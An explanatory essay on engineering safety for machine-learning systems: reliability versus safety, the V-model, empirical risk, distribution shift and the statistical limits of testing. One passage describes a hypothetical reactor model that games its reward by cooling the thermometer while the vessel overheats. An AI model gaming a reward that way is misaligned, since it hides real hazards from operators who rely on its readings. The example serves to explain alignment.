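# Does making learning systems safe, and not just reliable, require new engineering disciplines?

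## What is the difference between a reliable system and a safe one?

Machine learning is a way of making software from data. Programmers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and an algorithm tunes those numbers against examples, so programmers don't write out the steps themselves as they do in conventional software. Engineers call the result a trained model. Trained models now spot pedestrians for cars, help doctors read X-rays and answer questions in ordinary language. In some of these uses, a mistake can hurt people.

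Engineers developed methods for dangerous systems such as aircraft, nuclear plants and railways long before machine learning. These methods, known collectively as established safety engineering, have a good record. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, puts the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, which means a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Engineers disagree about whether these methods carry over to trained models, partly because people say "safe" when they mean "reliable".

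Training takes several forms. In supervised learning, developers supply examples with the right answers attached, such as street photographs labelled "pedestrian", and the model learns to label new photographs. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward in total. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start with self-supervised learning. The algorithm hides part of the data, typically the next word of a sentence, and adjusts the model until it predicts the hidden part well. Developers pick the examples and the rewards, but they don't write the rules that the model ends up applying.

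### The vocabulary

A specification is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough to check the system against. Reliability is how consistently a system meets its specification over a stated time and in stated conditions. Engineers often express it as a mean time between failures. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses an example to show why the conditions matter. A driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not prevent the crash, but nobody would call them unreliable, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

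Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether or not the system meets its specification. The definition says "unacceptable" because every system carries some risk. Safety engineers measure risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and the National Academies committee considers a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates for that use. For example, an air force may tolerate more risk than an airline flying the same aircraft, and the Wright brothers accepted far more than either.

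A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning, gives the example of a delivery robot travelling too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. The robot is in a hazardous state even if the pavement is empty. Safety engineers focus on hazards because they can change how the robot behaves but have very little control over who steps in front of it.

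Security is a system's ability to withstand people or programs that deliberately try to make it misbehave. Assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system will not cause a stated harm more often than a stated rate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of once in a million demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. They say the usual requirement is less than one failure in a billion for the computer-based control systems that set the standard in safety engineering. Engineers often present their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome recent work that makes AI systems more reliable, but they deny that it amounts to assurance. Halving a model's error rate,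 for example, does not by itself justify confidence that the rate will stay below a given bound.

Engineers of dependable systems and AI researchers use the same words differently. The engineers treat safety as one property among several, alongside reliability and security, while AI researchers tend to use "safety" for whatever they generally require of a system. The National Academies committee considered only physical harm to people, property and the environment, while the Carnegie Mellon chapter includes stress, financial loss and political polarisation. An engineer and an AI researcher can therefore agree that a system is "safe" after checking for quite different things.

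*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard engineering account of how a system goes wrong, which has three stages. A fault is the cause, such as a programmer's mistake or a damaged wire, and it can lie dormant for years. When some input or condition activates the fault, it produces an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system. If the error spreads until the system delivers the wrong service to its users, the system has failed. Suppose a programmer of the delivery robot mishandles temperatures below zero, which is the fault. On the first frosty morning the program stores a wrong value for the robot's speed, which is the error, and the robot then drives too fast, which is the failure. The chain can continue, since the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it.

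Bloomfield and Rushby turn this chain into a diagram with four states: working properly, in error, failed safely and failed unsafely. Rigorous design and programming keep a system out of the error state. Fault tolerance brings it back from an error before it fails. Failure management comes last and aims to make any failure that still occurs a safe one. A train that breaks down and halts is just as unreliable as one that crashes equally often, but it fails safely.

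### Leveson's two-part claim

"High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety," Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World*. She rejects the assumption, which she considers pervasive in engineering, that accidents will not happen if components do not fail. The stopped train illustrates that reliability is not necessary. Human operators have also often prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that turned out to be dangerous in the circumstances, even though this made them unreliable by the procedure's standard. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979, operators followed their training, and Leveson counts that among the causes.

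Her simplest physical example is a pressure tank. Thicker walls make the tank stronger, so it ruptures less often, which by definition makes it more reliable. But a stronger tank may not rupture until the pressure is higher, and that can do more damage. Suppose a company's tanks rupture twice a century, doing one unit of damage each time. With thicker walls, they rupture once a century but do three units of damage. The tanks are twice as reliable, but the expected damage per century has risen from two units to three.

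The thicker wall would be safer if it cut ruptures to a tenth, because expected damage would then fall even with the worse explosions. The cause of the ruptures matters too, since more metal simply helps against corrosion at normal working pressure. The tank example therefore shows that a more reliable system can be less safe, but not how often this happens. An engineer who measures only the time between ruptures cannot tell whether a thicker wall has made the tank safer. The Carnegie Mellon chapter suggests instead adding a valve that releases gas when the pressure climbs too high, which can make even thinner walls safe enough.

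A valve has to release its contents somewhere, though, and in Leveson's other main example the harm came from that release. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser that took heat out of the reaction. The programmers had instructions that, if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all controlled variables as they were.

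One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as its requirements specified. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

No component had failed, and the release would still have happened with better sensors or more carefully tested code. Leveson's remedy is to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. She remarks that engineers who had foreseen this sequence of events would have made that change rather than calculate how likely the sequence was.

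Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon, draws a different lesson from the same accident. In *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), she says that the plant's engineers, who gave the instruction, and the programmers, who carried it out, understood it differently. To the engineers, "controlled variables" were quantities such as temperature and pressure, but to the programmers they were values in the software, such as valve settings. The computer therefore held the valve steady and the temperature climbed, when holding the temperature steady would have required it to keep adding cooling water.

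Shaw's reading raises the question of whether anything failed, and the answer depends on the definition of failure. For Avižienis and colleagues, a service fails if it departs from its specification or if the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". By that standard the reactor's software failed, and the fault was in a sentence of its requirements. By Leveson's narrower definition, the software worked and the design of the whole system was wrong. The disagreement is partly about wording, but engineers can test software against a written specification and have no comparable test against a purpose that nobody wrote down. Leveson's definition preserves that distinction, which is a good reason to prefer it.

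Leveson's account of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, is similar to the reactor example. As the craft descended, its landing legs unfolded and generated spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The onboard software treated the signals as evidence of touchdown, as its engineers had been told it should, and shut off the engines too early.

Commercial aviation is an awkward case for Leveson because it has pursued safety largely through reliability and has done very well. Manufacturers trace each hazard to particular components, give every component a target failure rate and add backups. Leveson's white paper credits this success partly to the slow pace of change in aircraft design, which lets engineers apply what they learn from each accident to the next aircraft. Few technologies change faster than machine learning, so aviation's approach is harder to follow there.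 Leveson's claim that reliability is not necessary for safety holds where a system has a safe state to fall back on, as when a nuclear plant can shut down or a train can stop. But an aircraft in mid-flight often has no such state, so reliability is close to necessary for its safety.

The *Safety* chapter observes that discussions of safety in machine learning quickly turn to accuracy, which is how often the model is right, and robustness, which is whether its answer stays about the same when the input changes slightly. Both are aspects of reliability. Even if the delivery robot's pedestrian detector made half as many errors, each remaining error could still lead the robot to hit someone unless another part of the robot prevented the collision.

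### How two earlier disciplines began

Reliability engineering developed alongside military electronics after the Second World War. Its practitioners duplicate components, run them below their rated load and replace them on a schedule. System safety, the tradition Leveson belongs to, has a separate origin. She told MIT News that aerospace engineers created it in the 1950s for America's intercontinental missiles. The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and pilots got most of the blame. Pilot error could not explain missile explosions, because missiles had no pilots. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles had exploded in their silos. In one accident that Leveson recounts, the designers of a silo elevator had planned its counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it. Nobody had considered that the crew would need to lower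 the missile after a test while it was still fuelled. The mechanism failed when the missile had five feet left to descend.

Until then each designer and manager had looked after safety in his own part of the project, and problems where the parts met went unnoticed. Aviation engineers usually investigated each accident and removed its cause, a practice they called "fly-fix-fly". The missiles carried nuclear warheads, so the military could not wait for accidents to learn from. The Air Force issued a specification for system safety in 1962 and wrote a formal safety programme into the contract for its next missile, Minuteman. NASA took up the approach after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, and a standard for the whole Defense Department followed in 1969. A reliability engineer starts with a component and asks what happens if it breaks, whereas a system safety engineer starts with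 a hazard, such as an overheating reactor, and works back to every combination of correct and incorrect behaviour that could cause it.

In late 1967 a NATO study group recommended a conference on the problems of software production, and more than fifty people from eleven countries met in Garmisch, Germany, in October 1968. According to the conference report, *Software Engineering*, edited by Naur and Randell (1969), the organisers chose the phrase "software engineering" as a provocation, implying that software makers needed the theoretical foundations and practical disciplines that older branches of engineering already had. Meyer (2013), in *The origin of "software engineering"*, traces the phrase back more than two years before the conference. In the usual account, the delegates proclaimed a discipline whose contents nobody had yet defined, and a second meeting in Rome a year later could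 not agree on its core techniques. The historical essay *Dijkstra's Crisis* cautions that this account, repeated from book to book, probably misjudges the conference's importance. Practice did fall short of the name, though. Shaw (2002), in *Prospects for an Engineering Discipline of Software*, called the term "a statement of aspiration" and found that software practice still differed significantly from older forms of engineering. In her 2026 lecture she was still urging software engineers to act like engineers.

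### What would count as a new discipline

Such aspirations can be measured against Shaw's definition of engineering. In a 2015 talk reported by InfoQ (2015), she described it as creating cost-effective solutions to practical problems by applying codified knowledge, which is knowledge organized and written down so that others can use it without repeating the original mistakes. Roman bridge-builders had plenty of experience but no theory. They learned from repairs and applied the lessons to the next bridge. A general theory that could support bridge design arrived only in the 18th century.

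Codified knowledge makes routine design possible. Shaw distinguishes routine design, which adapts a familiar solution, from innovative design, which looks for a new solution to an unfamiliar problem. Most engineering is routine, and Shaw's *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software* explains why that is a strength: engineering "enables ordinary people to do things that formerly required virtuosos". The definition of engineering includes cost because an engineer has to know when a thing is good enough, as well as how to make it better.

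System safety meets this description in an unusual way. It deals with new kinds of systems that have no familiar design, so its standards mostly set out a procedure for finding and controlling hazards and seldom specify the finished product.

People who say that machine learning needs a new discipline can mean three different things. To see the differences, suppose the owners of the English reactor replaced its old control program with a trained model.

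The engineers might keep using established safety engineering and add new techniques to it. They would list the hazards as before, including overheating, and ask how the model could go wrong and what would follow if it did, just as they do for a valve. They would need some extra tools, such as a way to detect that the current readings resemble nothing in the training data. But the profession, its standards and its safety cases would stay the same. Hazard-analysis methods like Leveson's, which researchers have already applied to some AI systems, fit this approach.

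The National Academies committee goes further in its report, finding that putting machine learning safely into physical systems "requires a new engineering discipline" that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering. The committee argues that this is necessary because the two fields have different methods, standards and cultures. Machine-learning researchers have concentrated on how well a component performs in isolation, whereas safety standards require components whose workings engineers can interpret and trace. At the reactor, whoever selects the training data would have to know which rare plant conditions are dangerous, and whoever analyses the hazards would have to know how models behave on kinds of data that were rare in their training. At present those tend to be different people with different educations. In Shaw's terms, the committee is calling for a new profession with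 its own codified knowledge.

The third meaning concerns the aims that a system picks up in training. A learned motivation is an aim that a trained system acts as if it pursues; the term implies nothing about inner experience. Suppose the developers reward the reactor model for steady temperature readings. The model might learn to keep the vessel at a steady temperature, or it might learn to run the cooling water past the thermometer while the rest of the vessel heats up, which would earn the same reward. Alignment means getting a system's learned motivations to match what its developers and users intend. Those who want a new science here want to predict, before training starts, which of the two aims a given reward will produce. The National Academies committee left the wider debate about AI safety outside its scope but said the concerns deserved serious attention.

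These claims are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Standards committees can adopt techniques, and universities can train a profession. A missing science is harder to supply, as the history of steam power shows. High-pressure steam engines spread in the first half of the 19th century, and their boilers often exploded. According to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, engineers of the time learned a good deal about thermodynamics and the strength of materials, but they had little understanding of how pressure built up inside a boiler or how corrosion affected it. They added safety devices, which did not work because the designers did not know what they were protecting against. The necessary understanding came only well after the middle of the century.

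## How does a learned system differ from written software?

Unlike the makers of those early boilers, people who write flight software can usually explain why each part of their design is there, because they follow a development process called the V-model. A team starts at the top left of the V by specifying what the whole system must do, then works down through increasingly detailed specifications of its parts. At the bottom, programmers write the code. The team then works up the right side, testing single modules, then groups of modules, then the complete system, each against the specification at the same level on the left. The National Academies committee says the process aims to catch mistakes early, because a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix when it is found late.

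Engineers verify a system by checking it against its specification, and validate it by checking that it suits its purpose. On Leveson's reading, the software at the English reactor would have passed verification but failed validation.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, adds a strict traceability rule, which Zietsman (2026) describes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. If a program's failure could cause a catastrophic accident, every requirement must be traceable to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code must be traceable to a requirement. An auditor reports code without a requirement as a problem, even if the code works correctly.

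### Examples instead of a specification

Suppose a company wants a camera system that spots pedestrians for a self-driving car. The requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" is easy to write at the top of the V. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, lists what the requirements at the next level down would have to specify: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, how much of the person a parked car may hide, and how many wrong answers in a row are tolerable before the car does something dangerous. The company can put numbers on distances and wrong answers. But nobody knows how to write down what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels, which is why the company wants machine learning.

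Burton writes a contract for the model. Whenever an input meets certain assumptions, such as a minimum level of daylight, the output must meet certain guarantees, such as finding every adult within 50 metres. The contract states what the model must achieve but not how. In written software, engineers would specify how in a detailed design. With machine learning, as the National Academies committee puts it, "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples".

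No collection of examples covers every combination of light, clothing and posture, so this specification is always incomplete. Engineers have to assume that the model behaves smoothly between examples. For example, a model trained on people standing 20 and 25 metres away should also cope with someone at 22 metres. The committee warns that some learning algorithms make such smooth behaviour hard to achieve.

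According to Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, developers usually pool data from as many sources as possible, including much that was collected for other purposes. The committee wants engineers to design the data instead. They would divide driving conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and specify how many examples of each the model needs and how those examples must vary. They can estimate how much data they need to reach the target accuracy by testing how quickly accuracy improves as they add data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) goes further and gives the dataset its own V-model, which pairs requirements with checks.

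For systems built on large language models, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes developers who turn the requirements directly into a test. They assemble reference answers, a scoring guide and a pass mark, and rerun the test for as long as the system is in use. This is convenient, but it loses a check from the V-model, in which engineers write the specification and the test separately and a disagreement between them can expose a mistake. If the test is the specification, a case that the developers forgot is missing from both. The committee suggests having several teams draw up data requirements independently to see whether the results agree, which would help here too.

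### No path from requirement to code

At the bottom of the V, training replaces programming. Engineers generally cannot point to the numbers in a trained network that implement the requirement about pedestrians, because the same numbers also help to recognise dogs and cyclists. As a result, according to a European aviation report that Zietsman quotes, "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." Under a literal reading of DO-178C, the whole network would be code without a requirement.

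*Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) proposes a partial solution. Engineers would record their requirements in machine-readable files that link each requirement to a measurement and then to a test result. The earlier work the paper cites does not define this chain of links. An auditor could then see which test supports which requirement. But the chain ends at the model's outputs and does not explain how the network produced them.

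A learned system can get the right answer for a bad reason. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A code reviewer would reject the rule "if there is snow, it is a bear" if a programmer had written it, but the system learned this one from its training data. Such a pattern, which holds in the data but not in the world, is called a spurious correlation. Testing on more photographs from the same collection would not reveal it, since the bears stand in snow there too. The committee recommends changing the backgrounds to see whether the answers change, and using tools that show which part of an image led to an answer, though it says both methods need further development.

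### Why a low average is not safety

The training algorithm does have an exact goal, which is to make an average as small as possible. Each training example pairs an input *x*, such as a photograph, with a right answer *y*. A loss function *L* measures how far the model's answer, *h*(*x*), is from the right one. Given *m* examples, the algorithm looks for the model *h* with the lowest value of

*R*(*h*) = (1/*m*) × [*L*(*h*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + *L*(*h*(*x*₂), *y*₂) + … + *L*(*h*(*x*ₘ), *y*ₘ)]

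Statisticians call this value the empirical risk, and the method empirical risk minimisation. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical risk is the error rate. It differs from the risk that safety engineers measure because it does not account for how much harm an error does.

Suppose two pedestrian detectors are tested on 100,000 street scenes, 1,000 of which show something rare, such as a pedestrian stepping out at dusk. Detector A errs on 0.3% of both common and rare scenes, so it makes 300 mistakes, about three of them in rare scenes. Detector B errs on 0.1% of the common scenes and 20% of the rare ones, so it makes 99 mistakes in common scenes and 200 in rare ones. B makes one fewer mistake than A overall, but it fails about 67 times as often in the rare scenes.

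Minimising the average error can even lead to more failures in rare scenes. A third model that never erred in common scenes but failed in 29% of the rare ones would make only 290 mistakes, so an algorithm that minimised the average would choose it over both A and B. The committee recommends correcting for this by giving some errors more weight. If a mistake in a rare scene counts ten times, A scores 327 and B scores 2,099. But developers can only do this for scenes they have thought of and have enough examples of.

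ACAS-Xu prevents collisions between drones and other aircraft by looking up instructions in large tables, each covering nearly 90 million possible encounters. The instruction is either that the way is clear or that the drone should turn left or right, weakly or strongly. The tables take up several gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate them. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of cases where the tables listed the way as clear, but in only 57% to 70% of cases where they listed a turn.

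Some of those disagreements may be harmless, since advising a strong left turn instead of a weak one counts as wrong. The networks are also small, and larger ones might do better. But the pattern is the same as in model B. "Clear" states fill a large and fairly uniform part of the tables, so they are easy to learn and dominate the average, while the networks do worst in the encounters that the system exists to handle.

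Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, made the general argument a decade earlier in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), which defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty. Risk covers harms whose probabilities are known, while epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that people could in principle obtain, including knowledge of the probabilities themselves. Empirical risk minimisation addresses only risk. The training examples may come from conditions that differ from those the system will be used in, and people may be unable to tell. Even if the conditions match, some kinds of input will have few or no training examples. For those inputs, the model's answers depend on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern that its design favours.

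Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, add that the usual loss function measures how far the system's answer is from the correct one, which need not match how much harm the error does to people. Mistaking a pedestrian for a lamp post can count the same as mistaking a lamp post for a pedestrian.

Varshney also objects that average error is a dependable measure only over many cases. A website that chooses news stories can judge its model over billions of clicks, but a hospital may use a diagnostic model on only a handful of patients, and for them the worst error matters more than the average one. This objection is weaker for a large fleet of cars, which encounters enough scenes for the average to be dependable. But the fleet will also drive in conditions that its training data hardly covered, and a low average error does not make it safe there.

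### When the world differs from the data

Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. For a self-driving lorry, it might be motorways in daylight and dry weather. The National Academies committee concludes that learned components have significant error rates even within this domain. Some errors come from gaps in the data or careless labelling, as when a person drawing boxes around pedestrians misses one, and more or better data can reduce these. Other errors remain however much data the developers collect. For example, a camera cannot see a pedestrian who is hidden behind a parked van.

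Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. The training data may lack part of the domain, such as stop signs in a dust storm. Developers may also have simulated some of it, because real examples of rare dangers are hard to collect, and the simulator may not match the road. The mix of cases may also change. If winter raises the share of rare scenes in the earlier example from 1% to 5%, model B's overall error rate rises from 0.3% to about 1.1%, although the model has not changed, while model A's stays at 0.3%. The committee says this often happens to medical imaging systems that are trained on data from patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital for veterans or a rural population.

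Learning theory is of little help because its guarantees only cover inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Dietterich points out that if a system operates mostly in a region of the input space that the training data covered poorly, its error can be arbitrarily large.

The committee also stresses that many systems work in an "open world", where new things keep appearing, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the developers collected their data. Each learned component therefore needs a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input resembles nothing in the training data. Novelty detectors are unreliable because a network learns only the features that its task requires. A network trained to tell buses from bicycles needs little more than size, so it may represent a tram exactly as it represents a bus, and the detector will not raise an alarm. Training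 the detector on new kinds of object is also awkward, because once engineers have collected examples of an object, they will usually want to train the main model to recognise it.

The part of the system that checks whether the car is still inside its design domain has a similar problem. If it uses a learned vision model to detect fog, the model can miss the fog and let the car keep driving.

Since mistakes are inevitable, the committee wants each component to output a confidence estimate with its result. These estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, so that results given a probability of 99% are right 99% of the time. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can then slow down to collect more sensor data. This approach differs from traditional safety engineering, in which engineers try to remove as much uncertainty as possible before the system goes into service. Calibration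 is also vulnerable to distribution shift, because engineers have to measure it under the conditions they expect.

All these protections depend on an assumption about which surprises are still to come. To estimate how well a novelty detector works, engineers hide some known objects from it during training and count how many it flags later. The estimate is right if the hidden objects are typical of those surprises, but the committee says nobody can check this before deployment. It concludes that current learned components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems.

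Dietterich is more hopeful. He argues that engineers can fit machine learning into the ordinary safety process with tools like AdvSim, a simulator that takes recorded traffic and changes the paths of nearby vehicles to make a self-driving system perform as badly as possible. Collisions rose by 376%. After the developers retrained the system with these hard cases added, it collided in 17.7% of them. The result shows that engineers can find and repair weaknesses without waiting for accidents. But 17.7% is a lot of collisions even for deliberately difficult traffic, and Dietterich leaves open how much additional rounds of retraining would help.

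### Can statistics carry the weight?

Shaw is more critical in her 2026 lecture, where she calls the statistical basis of machine learning "unsound", meaning that it does not permit rigorous reasoning. She says the foundation of large language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. In a V-model, the people who assemble a system, often from several suppliers' parts, rely on each part to meet a precise specification. A learned part's results can only be "probably approximately correct", a phrase Shaw takes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. She cites Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, who argues that the probabilistic nature of machine learning breaks the V-model.

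Safety engineers have always worked with probabilities, such as a target of one failure in a billion, but Shaw argues that the statistics in a language model are of a different kind. In older systems, chance enters through physical devices or varying inputs, whereas in a language model it is fundamental to how the model works.

A learned system's failure rate is harder to predict than a mechanical part's. An engineer can predict how often a valve will stick because similar valves under similar loads have stuck at a steady rate for years. A pedestrian detector's failure rate depends on how often each kind of scene occurs, and Burton says nobody can ever fully know this for something as complex as driving. Any measured rate is therefore an approximation. Regulators face the same problem. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the European aviation regulator wants developers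 to put a numerical limit on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. The regulator admits in its own guidance that the limits available from theory are usually too loose to be useful for large networks.

Shaw's claim is strongest in this narrower form. Assurance can rest on statistics, but only if they stay valid in the conditions of use, and for many learned systems nobody has such statistics. Shaw proposes replacing the traditional specification with a "credential", which lists what people know about each property of a component, how credible that knowledge is, and where it came from. An entry for the pedestrian detector might be "misses at dusk: under 1%; medium confidence; measured on a test track". Engineers would decide how much confidence each use requires.

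### How much of this is new?

Shaw first proposed credentials in the 1990s, for handwritten software. She says real specifications have always been incomplete and have kept changing. Dangerous requirements, like those at the English reactor, also predate machine learning.

Engineers also have long experience with components whose behavior they cannot guarantee. Shaw describes a 1995 report by David Garlan and colleagues, who tried to build a system from parts designed for reuse. Several of the parts had each been written to control the program's main loop, and their documentation gave no warning of the conflict. It is also not new for data to determine what a program does. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. According to Shaw, the company had validated its code months earlier and thought of the update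 as only data.

In these respects machine learning differs from written software in degree. Its specifications have larger gaps, and more of its behavior depends on data. The Carnegie Mellon chapter *Safety* concludes that engineers should treat a model as an unreliable component and design the rest of the system accordingly. Written software can also face open worlds. A hand-written pedestrian detector would encounter vehicles its programmers had never seen, and would probably handle them worse than a learned one.

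A learned model differs in kind from written software because it contains no reasons for what it does. A company that buys a software component may not see its source code, but the supplier has the code and can find out why the component behaves as it does. The developer of a trained network can inspect every number in it and still be unable to say why it took a cyclist for a signpost. If a programmer forgot about wheelchairs, a colleague can read the rules and work out what the program would do with one. With a network, engineers usually have to show it a wheelchair and see what happens, and they learn only how it handles that wheelchair in that light. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because working out the behaviour of a program with millions of lines could take weeks.

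This difference matters less when engineers have a complete specification and can check every input. For ACAS-Xu, the original tables give the right answer for every encounter they cover, so engineers can run a network on all of those encounters and keep the table's entry wherever the network is wrong. This arrangement, called a safety net, works even if nobody understands the network. A pedestrian detector has no such table, and its possible inputs are too many to check. Even for black-and-white pictures of 20 by 20 pixels, there are more possible pictures than atoms in the observable universe, so engineers have to judge the detector from a sample.

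## Can testing show that a learned system is safe?

Engineers can judge a pedestrian detector from a sample only if the sample is large enough, and a short calculation gives the size. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want that probability to be low for any system bad enough to reject. If they settle on 5%, they need

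(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The last step works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*. To support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand trials, a system has to complete about 3,000 trials without failing. One failure raises the required number to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

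Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. The phrase means that a system with a failure rate of *p* or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. The probability that the system's failure rate is below *p* may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a paper for RAND, an American research organisation. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same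 fleet, and about 96 people would die during the test. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars have no higher an injury rate. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, though robotaxis have since driven much further.

### A billion hours

The usual target for a critical system on a commercial aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this is less excessive than it sounds. If one critical system just meets the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

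By the 3/*p* formula, 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby give a figure of 115,000 years, or one billion hours, because they ask a slightly different question: how long must a system run before it has even odds of running for a billion hours more? Littlewood and Strigini had worked out the answer. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. That observer should put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at

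*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for a billion hours without failure has an even chance of running for a billion more. By the first formula, the same test gives only 63% confidence that the failure rate is below the target. Either way, the test is infeasible, because it would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

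Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA independently reached the same conclusion in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy of a system that just met this target would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail.

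They also considered whether engineers, who normally repair each fault they find, could project the resulting improvement forward. As researchers removed faults from one experimental program, its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If the trend had continued, they would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the flight-control target, and finding the last of these would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them achieves less. In the military system they studied, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault. For a trained model, the repair is often more training, which can change its answers to inputs unrelated to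 the original fault.

The other solution is to test faster, which works for some systems. If a system receives one input a month in service and testers can run ten a second, they can reach the target in 16 days. But a flight-control computer already receives ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so testers can't test it much faster than that.

### How regulators certify aircraft anyway

Regulators certify aircraft software, and it has an excellent record. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), no modern aircraft accident has come from software failing to meet its safety requirements. When software contributed to an accident, the requirements themselves were wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

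This confidence comes mostly from understanding the design. Engineers trace each requirement to code, then review and test the code until they have good reason to believe it has few or no faults. Software without faults does not fail, however long it runs. The observer in Littlewood and Strigini's formula lacks this knowledge of the design and therefore needs a billion hours.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for combining prior confidence with test results. Ordinary Bayesian statistics starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as results come in. Tests of very reliable systems nearly always end without a failure, so the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and choosing them for mathematical convenience may introduce assumptions that nobody can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical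 Systems from Operational Testing*, require engineers to state only a partial belief that they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Infinitely many sets of starting probabilities fit that belief, and the method uses whichever gives the most pessimistic answer.

Suppose a design review leaves engineers 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults at all. They know nothing about how often it would fail in the remaining 5% of cases. The system then runs for *n* hours without failing. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have survived those *n* hours. To survive ten more stretches of the same length, it would have to be lucky eleven times in all, so the chance that the real system runs for another 10*n* hours is

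(0.95 + 0.05*x*¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05*x*)

Nobody knows *x*, so the engineers use the value that gives the lowest result. That value is about 0.78, which gives 96%. This value of *x* corresponds to a fault rare enough to go unnoticed during the test but common enough to appear soon afterwards. Without any prior confidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a one in eleven chance, or 9%, of another 10*n* hours without failure.

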